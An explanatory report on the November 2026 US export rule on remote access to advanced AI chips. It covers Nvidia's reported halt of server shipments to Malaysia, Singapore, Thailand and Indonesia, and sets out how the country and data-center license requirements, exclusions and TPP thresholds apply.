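# How Nvidia and its server partners worked to comply with US cloud export licensing in November 2026

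## The shipment halt and the rule behind it

On November 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing those chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A new US export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), had taken effect a week earlier. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licenses. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any of those four countries or to Brazil (the country license requirement). It also requires a license to send them anywhere in the world if they are for a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries (the data center license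 requirement).

Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not release their orders, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The Financial Times relied on three people familiar with the matter, who did not know whether the halt was a pause while Nvidia and its partners worked through the new requirements or something longer. Nvidia declined to comment to the newspaper, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Dell and Supermicro did not respond, nor did ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, or Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. Reuters contacted Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro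 outside business hours and got no immediate reply. It attributed the story to the Financial Times without confirming it independently.

The account of the halt comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. They were specific about who had told what to whom, and none of the companies denied it when given the chance. This is fairly good evidence that orders stopped, but it doesn't show how long they will stay stopped.

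The revenue at stake is large but hard to estimate. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before. That figure overstates sales to Southeast Asia because the subsidiary also records some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China. The reported halt does not include Brazil, which is under the same license requirement as the other four countries.

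Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned days before the rule came out, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. The board reinstated him on November 23. Many had hoped his return would lead to looser enforcement, but the Financial Times's sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hold back from carrying out the rule.

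### One server's route, and the law at each step

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial goods and technology that also have military uses. They apply to an item wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A Malaysian company that sells a server to another Malaysian company can therefore need a license, which is permission for the transaction from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Going ahead without a required license breaks US law even if every party is foreign.

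A server's route begins with Nvidia and a server maker. Nvidia designs its chips, and contract factories, mostly in Asia, make them. The "foreign direct product rule" extends the EAR, and so US jurisdiction, to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies regardless of destination, and the November rule doesn't change that, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

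The licenses a chip needs depend partly on its Export Control Classification Number, the code BIS gives each kind of controlled good. The most capable AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them as 4A090. Some servers have a different number because BIS separately controls another of their functions, such as encryption. A suffix on that number, as in 5A002.z, shows that the server also meets the AI chip criteria. The data center license requirement covers all of these, along with the related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, a component classified as 3A090.c.

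Next, the server maker sells the finished server to a cloud provider, a company that owns or operates servers in a data center and rents out their computing power. A shipment from the United States is an export, and one between two foreign countries is a reexport. A server assembled abroad may still be subject to the EAR. The regulations normally don't cover a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US content, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use this allowance when they know the chips are headed for a use that the data center license requirement covers.

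Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes a police investigation into this kind of shipment. The question was whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China. Police had arrested several people, and Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that they were accused of misleading the server suppliers about who would use the machines. Under the November rule, advanced servers on the same route would ordinarily need US authorization to enter Singapore and again to go on to Malaysia.

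Under the EAR, the exporter must find out whether a shipment needs a license and get one if it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) quoted the definition of an exporter in an advisory opinion as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. For a finished server, that will often be the server maker rather than Nvidia. In that case, Nvidia's power to stop a Dell shipment would come from its role as the chip supplier.

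Nvidia had used that position before. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, it introduced a "white list" of Asian companies that had passed tougher compliance checks, more than halving the number of customers it allowed to buy. That account, too, came from the Financial Times, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

Once a server is installed in a data center, it might never cross a border again, but the EAR also have a third category, the in-country transfer, which is a change in the end user or end use of an item within one foreign country. Selling the server to another company in the same country is a transfer, and under the November rule, so is putting it to a different use without moving it. If a data center starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, the owner, operator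 or other party responsible for the change must get a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

The last party in the chain is the tenant, the customer that rents the computing power. It receives no hardware; it sends in data and instructions and gets results back, perhaps from another continent. Before November 19, the tenant's nationality did not usually affect whether the cloud provider could buy the chips. Now, depending on two definitions, it can determine whether every earlier shipment in the chain needed a license.

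Under the rule, a company belongs to the country of its headquarters and also to that of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group therefore counts as Chinese, whatever address is on the rental contract. The rule applies to restricted-country companies, meaning those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It includes China, and US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

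The other defined term is "knowledge". The data center license requirement applies when the company shipping or transferring the chips has knowledge, at that moment, that they will serve such tenants. Under the EAR, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence" as well as certainty. A server maker with strong grounds to expect that its customer will rent to Chinese companies therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told it.

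The destination alone triggers the country license requirement, regardless of this kind of knowledge. This may be why the halt followed national borders. A company can read the destination off an order, but it has to investigate to find out who will rent the machines two years later, and it can still get the answer wrong.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

By 2026, a company from a restricted country already needed a US license to obtain advanced AI chips, and so did its foreign subsidiaries. That requirement did not cover renting the same chips from a cloud provider in Malaysia. The difference goes back to a 2009 advisory opinion, a four-page letter that BIS wrote long before it had controls on AI chips.

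The inquirer, whose name BIS removed, had asked in October 2008 how the EAR applied to the fairly new businesses of grid and cloud computing, in which customers ran programs on someone else's machines over the internet. BIS answered that providing computational capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also was not the exporter of data that a foreign customer produced on the machines and took away.

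BIS did set limits. A provider that sent its customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, would be exporting them. A separate provision, which covers services as well as goods, still forbade Americans to supply computing power without a license if they knew it would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Training a commercial language model falls well outside that provision.

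The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. The customer used an application on a remote server without downloading it, and the bureau found that the software had not been exported. Lawyers often cite the two letters together, but the second is narrower because it dealt with foreign users running programs on an American server and did not consider the rental of processors itself.

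The 2009 letter became much more important after BIS began restricting the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. US export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud providers bought Nvidia servers and leased the computing time, and Chinese demand helped pay for a data center boom, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia. US officials knew of the gap. In a December 2023 filing, the software industry group BSA (2023) wrote that it understood BIS to be considering limits on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule appeared almost three years later.

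BIS closed the gap by attaching the license requirement to the hardware behind the service, rather than by declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A sale, reexport or change of use needs a license if certain tenants will get computing power above a set threshold. Wiley reads the rule as considerably narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it. Renting to a Chinese company below the threshold still needs no license under the data center requirement. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, saying they do not pose the same threat. Cloud providers that already had large Chinese tenants got 90 days to obtain a license.

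*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the aim was to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments, so that nobody could get around those controls through data centers in third countries. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.) In the rule itself, BIS argues that with enough computing power a company can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The dangers it lists are the design of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

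The argument for the rule is hard to fault if the worry is what a Chinese company can do with the computing power, since it makes little difference whether the company owns the chip or rents it. Chinese companies did train models on rented chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The main objection is to the policy that the rule extends. Huang has long held that the United States should keep selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies because doing so deepens their dependence on American technology. China's leading labs still rely heavily on Nvidia processors, especially in the early stages of training, while Beijing pushes for domestic alternatives. The government can cite this reliance as evidence that cutting off access would hurt the labs, while Huang can cite it as evidence of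 what the United States stands to lose.

### From release to halt in ten days

The rule moved quickly once it was out:

- **November 16.** BIS released the 132-page text, though its press release bears the date November 15. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. President Trump left for Asia the same day, with a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen planned for that Thursday, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).
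- **November 19.** The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and came into force at once. This was the Thursday of the planned meeting.
- **November 26.** The Financial Times reported the halt.

BIS issued this as an "interim final" rule, which becomes binding before the agency takes public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the power to skip the round of comments that agencies normally hold first. The same document tightens the checks that chip foundries and packagers must make on the companies whose designs they handle, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

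Nvidia and the server makers therefore had three days to comply after seeing the text, and no earlier draft to prepare from. A week after the rule took effect, a cloud provider executive complained to the Financial Times that there was still "no guidance on execution".

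## Working out which license a shipment needs

Before releasing an order for advanced Nvidia servers, a server maker has to answer five questions, most conveniently in this order:

1. Do the chip controls cover the item?
2. Which country is it going to?
3. Who owns the buyer?
4. What will the data center do with it, and for whom?
5. Does an exemption apply?

The destination, the owner and the use can each create a license requirement, even if the other two don't.

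### The item, the destination and the owner

The item is usually easy to classify, since the control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 cover Nvidia's leading data center products. BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that servers with a ".z" number are also covered when they contain the most capable chips.

The controls also cover related technology, so a server maker that sends controlled production data to a factory in Malaysia has to check whether that transfer needs a license, as it does for hardware shipments.

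Shipments fall into three groups by destination. The first group is countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, for which the November rule restores earlier license requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. These are US lists of countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, or that are under an arms embargo. The second group is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule adds because of the risk that chips will be diverted. The third group includes Japan and Germany, where the destination alone does not create a license requirement.

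The Secretary of Commerce may add a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements, import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. A server maker that checks the destination when it takes an order should therefore check it again before shipping.

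The November rule narrowed the written license requirement in § 742.6 from all destinations worldwide to the five countries, including Malaysia. *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), shows that in June 2026 the text still required a license to send the most capable chips, and servers containing them, "to or within any destination worldwide". That requirement was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Companies shipping to Malaysia in the meantime were relying on that announcement, since the text still required a license. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity during this period about which parts of the old rule remained valid. BIS does intend to enforce the new requirement, so the change tightened the rules for Malaysia in practice.

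The buyer's ownership matters because the November 2023 license requirement for sales to restricted-country companies remains in place alongside the new ones. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that the requirement covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The requirement is based on which company receives the chips, so it applies whether or not that company rents any of them out.

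### Two requirements that are easy to confuse

The country license requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, depends on where the goods are going. The data center license requirement, in the new § 744.24, is what lawyers call an end-use control because it depends on what the data center will do with the goods.

| | Country license requirement | Data center license requirement |
|---|---|---|
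| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Anywhere in the world |
| What triggers it | A shipment to one of the five countries, or a transfer within one | Knowledge that the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies |
| Whether Chinese tenants matter | No | Yes, above 12 million TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power |
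| Main exemption | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the shipper reports | Commercial recommender systems |

The new restrictions apply to shipments to data centers anywhere that have tenants from countries under US arms embargoes. On the day BIS released the rule, Johnson incorrectly described them as restrictions on shipments to data centers in those countries. The article also said companies with "pending or ongoing chip sales" had 90 days to obtain licenses, but that period is only for data centers that already had large Chinese tenants. A server maker that relied on the article might have kept shipping to Malaysia without a license until February.

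EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), published the same day, described the five-country requirement as a separate provision and the 90 days as applying to operators of existing facilities.

The difference matters most to a Malaysian cloud provider that has no Chinese tenants and doesn't want any. The data center license requirement does not affect it, but its supplier still needs a license to ship it new servers, because the country license requirement applies regardless of who the tenants are. Evidence about the provider's customers might still help the supplier's application.

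The exemption for recommender systems also applies only to the data center license requirement. Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center is used only to choose which videos to show users of a Chinese company's app. Its supplier might not need a data center license, but would still need a license to send the servers to Malaysia.

The country license requirement also covers transfers within a country, so it affects servers that arrived before the rule. A Johor company that bought servers in 2025 needs no new country license to keep running them as before, but it needs one to sell them to another Malaysian company. This makes used servers harder to sell and probably makes them worse collateral for a loan.

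### Who has to apply

Both requirements fall on whoever makes the export, reexport or transfer, so the applicant can change as the goods move along the chain.

Nvidia is responsible for the license when it ships chips or complete systems to one of the five countries itself. When Dell or Supermicro controls the shipment of a finished server, the server maker is responsible. A reseller that takes delivery in Japan and then sends the machines to Thailand is making a reexport and is responsible for that license. A data center operator becomes responsible when it sells its servers or changes their use in a way the rule covers, but its tenants do not need to apply for a license.

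Under the data center license requirement, a server maker needs a license if it knows when it ships that the customer has large Chinese tenants. If the customer takes them on a year later, whoever is responsible for the change of use must get the license. The original seller does not have to retroactively license a shipment that needed no license when it left.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) forbid anyone to sell, finance or forward goods knowing that a violation is about to occur. Nvidia would therefore face legal risk itself if it supplied chips for servers that it knew Dell was about to send to Malaysia without a license.

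The Malaysian buyer has the most to gain from the license, but it normally has to wait for its supplier to apply.

### The exclusion for American companies

The biggest exemption from the country license requirement is for American customers. A server maker may ship to one of the five countries without a license if the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has a US ultimate parent, and if the shipper meets BIS's reporting requirements.

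Morrison Foerster adds that the American company must be the ultimate consignee or the end user. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, not a middleman who passes them on. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro are all American, but this does not help them sell to a Malaysian customer. Sending the servers through Dell's warehouse in Malaysia should make no difference either, since the customer would still be the final recipient.

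The exclusion benefits the customer, but the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file the reports. BIS has posted instructions on its website under "Exclusion Note Submission", with a warning that they may change. The cloud executive complained in November of having no guidance, but by early December BIS had also posted answers to frequently asked questions about the rule.

The exclusion applies only if the shipper meets the reporting requirements. Otherwise, the ordinary license requirement applies and the shipment may have broken the law. A server maker therefore needs a working reporting process before it relies on the exclusion, and setting one up could delay even orders that need no license.

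It also has to be sure who the recipient is. An American cloud company that puts its own servers in a building owned by a Malaysian landlord should qualify for the exclusion, because the American company receives and operates the machines. A Malaysian cloud provider that buys servers and rents all of them to an American tenant is a harder case. Although a Chinese tenant can trigger a license requirement, BIS has traditionally held that a tenant receives a service, not hardware. On that view, the Malaysian provider is both the consignee and the end user, so having an American tenant probably doesn't make the exclusion apply.

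A shipment to a company with an American headquarters can still need a license. The exclusion lifts only the country license requirement, so an American cloud company that rents heavily to Chinese companies from its Malaysian site can still trigger the data center license requirement. The 2023 ownership requirement also remains. If a company headquartered in California has a Chinese ultimate parent, its supplier needs a license to send advanced servers to its data center in Malaysia.

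### Goods in transit and goods in factories

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule has a conditional 30-day "savings clause" for qualifying shipments already en route. Counted from November 19, the 30 days end on December 19. In earlier chip rules, BIS limited this kind of relief to goods that were already aboard a carrier, under an actual order, when the rule took effect.

The clause can only have helped a limited number of orders. Servers still on an assembly line on November 19 were not en route, even if the customer had paid for them long before. The clause also does not create a general grace period for existing contracts, so a company with a two-year supply agreement has to check each delivery under the new rule.

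Chips go to an assembler to be built into servers, and the assembler may be in one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, even when the final customer is in Texas. Under the country license requirement alone, those chips would need a license to enter the factory unless the US exclusion applied.

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) is meant for this kind of movement. Under a license exception in the EAR, shipments that meet its conditions don't need an individual license. When BIS introduced ACM in January 2025, the law firm King & Spalding described it as an exception for the development, production and storage of advanced chips.

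BIS created ACM in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which combined a worldwide license requirement with exceptions to keep lower-risk trade moving. Other exceptions covered shipments to 18 allied and partner countries and limited amounts of computing power per country. The November rule removed several of the exceptions but kept ACM. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but ACM may now keep factories in Malaysia and Thailand supplied.

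ACM covers making and storing the hardware, but not running a cloud service. A factory in Penang might receive chips under ACM, but when it sends out a finished server, the shipper has to make a new assessment based on the customer's country, owner and use. If the server is going to Japan, the destination doesn't create a license requirement. If it is going to a data center elsewhere in Malaysia, it counts as a transfer within the country and needs a license unless the customer qualifies for the US exclusion. Having the factory nearby therefore doesn't make licensing any easier for Malaysian customers.

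The exception probably matters most to Taiwanese and other foreign-owned assemblers. A factory with a US parent might be able to use the US exclusion for some incoming chips, if it counts as the ultimate consignee, but a Taiwanese-owned factory could not.

### Four orders

The following four orders are hypothetical. All are for advanced Nvidia servers, which are covered items. The servers had not left the factory by November 19, so the savings clause does not apply.

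The first buyer is a Malaysian-owned cloud provider in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. It rents only to Malaysian banks and universities. The server maker needs a license under the country license requirement because of the provider's location, not its owner or tenants. The US exclusion does not apply because the provider is not American, and ACM does not apply because it wants to run the servers rather than manufacture them. If it later begins renting to Chinese companies above the threshold, the provider itself will also need to apply for authorization for that change of use.

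If an American cloud company in the same building buys the same servers for itself, the country license requirement applies, but the US exclusion lifts it provided the server maker meets the reporting requirements. If the site supplies no significant computing power to restricted-country companies, the shipment can then go ahead without a license. If the site supplies them with computing power above the threshold and the server maker knows this, the server maker needs a license under the data center license requirement. The American company would itself need a license if it later replaced the servers and sold the old ones to a Malaysian buyer, because the sale would be a transfer within Malaysia to a company outside the exclusion.

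The third order is for a Japanese-owned data center in Japan that rents heavily to a Chinese AI company. Neither the location nor the owner creates a license requirement, but the tenant does if it rents computing power above the threshold and the shipper has knowledge of this. A server maker would find it hard to claim it didn't know about a data center's largest customer.

This order could raise a further difficulty if, for example, the Japanese operator wants the new servers for a local bank while the Chinese company keeps using machines that are already there. Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as covering items for use in a *data center* that supplies computing power above the threshold to restricted-country companies. Read literally, this includes the bank's servers. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country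 companies from the rest.

In the last case, a Singaporean provider does the same business from Malaysia. Both license requirements apply, the country requirement because the servers are going to Malaysia and the data center requirement because the tenant is Chinese. The provider doesn't qualify for the US exclusion, which would remove only the country requirement anyway. The server maker's application has to address both the tenant and the destination. Aolani, the Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, would be in this position with any Malaysian site it used to supply ByteDance above the threshold.

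### Singaporean companies buying in other countries

The Singaporean provider might decide to build in Japan instead. This could avoid the country license requirement, which almost certainly doesn't apply to every company with a headquarters in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the requirement "destination-based", and its summary of the rule covers chips sent to the five countries or transferred within them.

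When BIS has wanted a company's nationality to count, it has written this into the rule. The 2023 ownership requirement and the new data center license requirement both specify the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. In BIS's account of the country license requirement, the location of a headquarters matters only for the exclusion, which can lift the requirement for American companies, so a Singaporean headquarters does not create a requirement in a third country.

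A Singaporean provider with no Chinese tenants or owners could therefore receive servers in Japan without a license, even though the same order would need one in Singapore. This is odd if the concern is that particular companies will divert chips, since a dishonest buyer could choose to take delivery elsewhere. Moving the servers from Japan to Singapore or Malaysia afterwards would be a reexport that needs a license, but the requirement could be enforced only if someone noticed the move.

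Singapore's trade and digital ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the rule's impact on business, EconoTimes reported. They also said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

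## Measuring the computing power supplied to Chinese companies

The data center license requirement applies when a data center supplies restricted-country companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. To determine whether a customer exceeds the threshold, a server maker has to calculate a TPP figure from that customer's rental contracts.

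### From a data sheet to a TPP figure

The notes to control number 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

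The 2 is there because data sheets conventionally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The figure printed on a data sheet therefore already equals 2 × MacTOPS, and only the bit length is missing. For the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, the calculation goes like this:

1. Nvidia's data sheet for the main server version gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second.
2. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. The EAR count performance without it, which is half as much: 1,979 trillion.
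3. 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

The 16-bit figure gives the same answer, as does a rough check against the AI Diffusion Rule, which set country quotas of 790,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. Using performance figures that include sparsity would double a customer's total.

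BIS also uses TPP to decide whether it controls a chip. A chip falls into the top category, 3A090.a, at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 5.92, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) explains that BIS added performance density so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many smaller chips. The November rule deals with the same problem for rented chips more directly, by adding up their TPP.

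### The threshold in chips and racks

The table below applies the formula to Nvidia's published figures. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

| Product | Peak operations per second, without sparsity | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Whole machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 chips |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of 8 chips |
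| GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 5,000 trillion at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks of 72 chips |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 35,000 trillion at 4 bits | 140,000 | 86 | 2 racks of 72 chips |

Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit figure would give only 40,000 TPP, but Nvidia designed the chip to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers, and the highest result counts. For Rubin, the choice between Nvidia's training and inference figures could decide whether a single rack exceeds the threshold. Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). A rack totals 10.1 million TPP using the training figure and 14.4 million using the inference figure. The inference figure relies on a compression technique that may or may not count as sparsity, so a cloud provider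 with one Rubin rack and a Chinese tenant would be wise to ask BIS.

TPP also leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it noticeably better at running large language models. TPP's advantage is that anyone can calculate it from a data sheet.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low by industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American* describes a deal, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which the Shanghai startup INF Tech rented 32 GB200 servers with about 2,300 chips from an Indonesian telecommunications company. At 40,000 TPP per chip, that is about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders also had a higher limit, 26.9 million TPP of chips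 per recipient per calendar year according to Export Compliance Daily, or about 1,700 H100s.

A tenant could still train or fine-tune a large model with 757 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. That would take about five months on 757 chips. V3 is well behind today's best models, but a company could also use the chips to fine-tune a newer model.

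### What counts as access

Morrison Foerster says the requirement applies when "access" exceeds the threshold. "Access" could mean the capacity a tenant has reserved, the capacity it could call on or the capacity it actually uses. The firm lists the threshold and how computing power is added up among the key issues companies should consider raising with BIS before comments close in January.

Different ways of counting can give very different totals. Suppose a cloud provider has 2,000 H100s that any customer can use on demand. Its Chinese customers have reserved none of them and have never used more than 500 at once. The total is zero if only reserved capacity counts, 7.9 million TPP if peak use counts and 31.7 million if every chip they could use counts. The provider could lower the last figure by capping how many chips its Chinese customers can use together, which would also give it a number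 to show its supplier.

Time causes a similar problem because TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing done. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day has access to 15.8 million TPP. A company that rents 700 for a year never exceeds 11.1 million but does about 255 times as much computing. If only the peak counts, the short rental needs a license and the long one doesn't. If BIS allowed averaging, a tenant that used 1,000 chips for 12 hours each night would average 7.9 million and stay under the licensing threshold. The word "access" fits the peak reading better, and that reading is safer for a provider.

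The total also depends on whether a provider has to add its Chinese tenants together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, each has about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" from a restricted country in one place and to supplying "companies" in another. The threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, which could mean the sum across one tenant's chips or across all tenants' chips. A provider that adds up all its Chinese tenants is safe on either reading.

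BIS's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China set a limit that is easier to check than the 12 million threshold. It capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter can calculate that from its own sales records. For the 12 million threshold, a server maker depends on the cloud provider's records, which may be in a form that suits billing rather than export control.

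### Linked data centers

The count covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", so a provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a tenant over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the sites can be far apart.

Suppose a provider has one site in Johor and another near Bangkok, and a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the provider's software treats the two sites as one pool and moves jobs between them, the sites are linked and their total of 12.7 million TPP is over the threshold. New servers for either site would then need a license under the data center requirement if the shipper knows about the arrangement. If the two sites run separately,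 each stays under the threshold.

Many cloud providers routinely connect their sites for backup and to keep services running when one site fails. Backing up data to a second site probably doesn't by itself make two data centers "a unified whole". Automatically moving a tenant's work to the second site when the first is full seems much closer to that. Many ordinary practices fall between these two cases, so a provider with twenty sites could reach very different totals depending on which practices BIS decides make sites a unified whole.

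The threshold applies to data centers, so a tenant can still spread its rentals across unconnected providers. A Chinese company with 700 H100s at each of five such providers would have 3,500 chips and 55 million TPP, and no provider would be over the limit. Training one large model would be harder, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and connections between distant sites are slow. Running finished models or many smaller experiments would be much less of a problem. If the tenant connected the five sites with its own software, BIS might consider them linked, but the providers might not know.

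### Resellers and later changes

The requirement covers "direct or indirect access", and computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted-country company. If a Malaysian data center leases 900 H100s to three Singaporean resellers, 300 each, and all three rent the chips to Chinese companies, the data center is indirectly supplying 14.2 million TPP, even though it has no Chinese customers of its own. The word "for" seems to also cover a contractor elsewhere that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, even if the Chinese company never logs in to the machines.

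BIS says it also wants to cover access through "connected cloud computing". It is less clear how this would apply to a Chinese company that buys a model's answers without renting the chips that produce them, because those chips may be serving thousands of other customers in the same second. A provider could estimate the Chinese share from the number of requests, but this would be much less precise than counting the chips in a contract.

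The total can change after delivery as well, and going over the threshold then counts as a change of use that needs a license. Signing a new tenant is the obvious way for this to happen, but a provider could also cross the line in ways that its sales staff might not notice:

- **Growth.** A tenant with 700 H100s that takes another 58 moves the data center from 11.1 million TPP to just over 12 million.
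- **Upgrades.** If the provider replaces 700 H100s with 700 B200s, the tenant still has 700 chips, but they now come to 25.2 million TPP.
- **Takeovers.** If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean tenant, all the computing power that the tenant rents goes to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent.
- **New links.** Joining two sites into one pool can put them over the limit together, even if no customer rents anything more.

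A provider that checks the total only when it signs a contract would miss most of these changes. It would need to recalculate whenever its tenants, hardware or network changed, preferably before the change took effect.

### American chips inside foreign products

For most destinations, the EAR's "de minimis" allowance exempts foreign-made products if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of their value. The data center requirement removes this allowance, which Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision because covered US chips still count after a manufacturer builds them into foreign products or mixes them with foreign parts.

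The allowance would rarely have helped the seller of a single AI server, since Nvidia's chips make up so much of the price. But it could have helped a manufacturer in Asia that sold a complete modular data center, with generators, cooling and networking, in which the American chips came to a fifth of the value. Without a see-through provision, the seller could have argued that the whole module was outside US control.

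According to Morrison Foerster, companies lose the allowance if anyone "at any point in the supply chain" knows of the prohibited use. An unsuspecting reseller might therefore lose it if the manufacturer or the data center knew about the Chinese tenant. A reseller of large systems would want written statements from its supplier and its customer.

The 12 million threshold is the same however much American content the servers have, so the lack of a de minimis allowance does not affect it.

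### Recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, covers a shopping site's product suggestions but not a general-purpose chatbot. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a chatbot that recommends products, or a model that writes advertisements and then selects which ones to show.

This matters because the largest Chinese internet companies, including ByteDance, use a great deal of computing power for recommendation. But it is hard to prove whether a tenant is running recommender systems or language models, because both run on the same Nvidia chips and the tenant can switch between them by loading different software. Some newer recommenders also use the transformer, the design behind most language models, so the two kinds of work look increasingly alike from outside.

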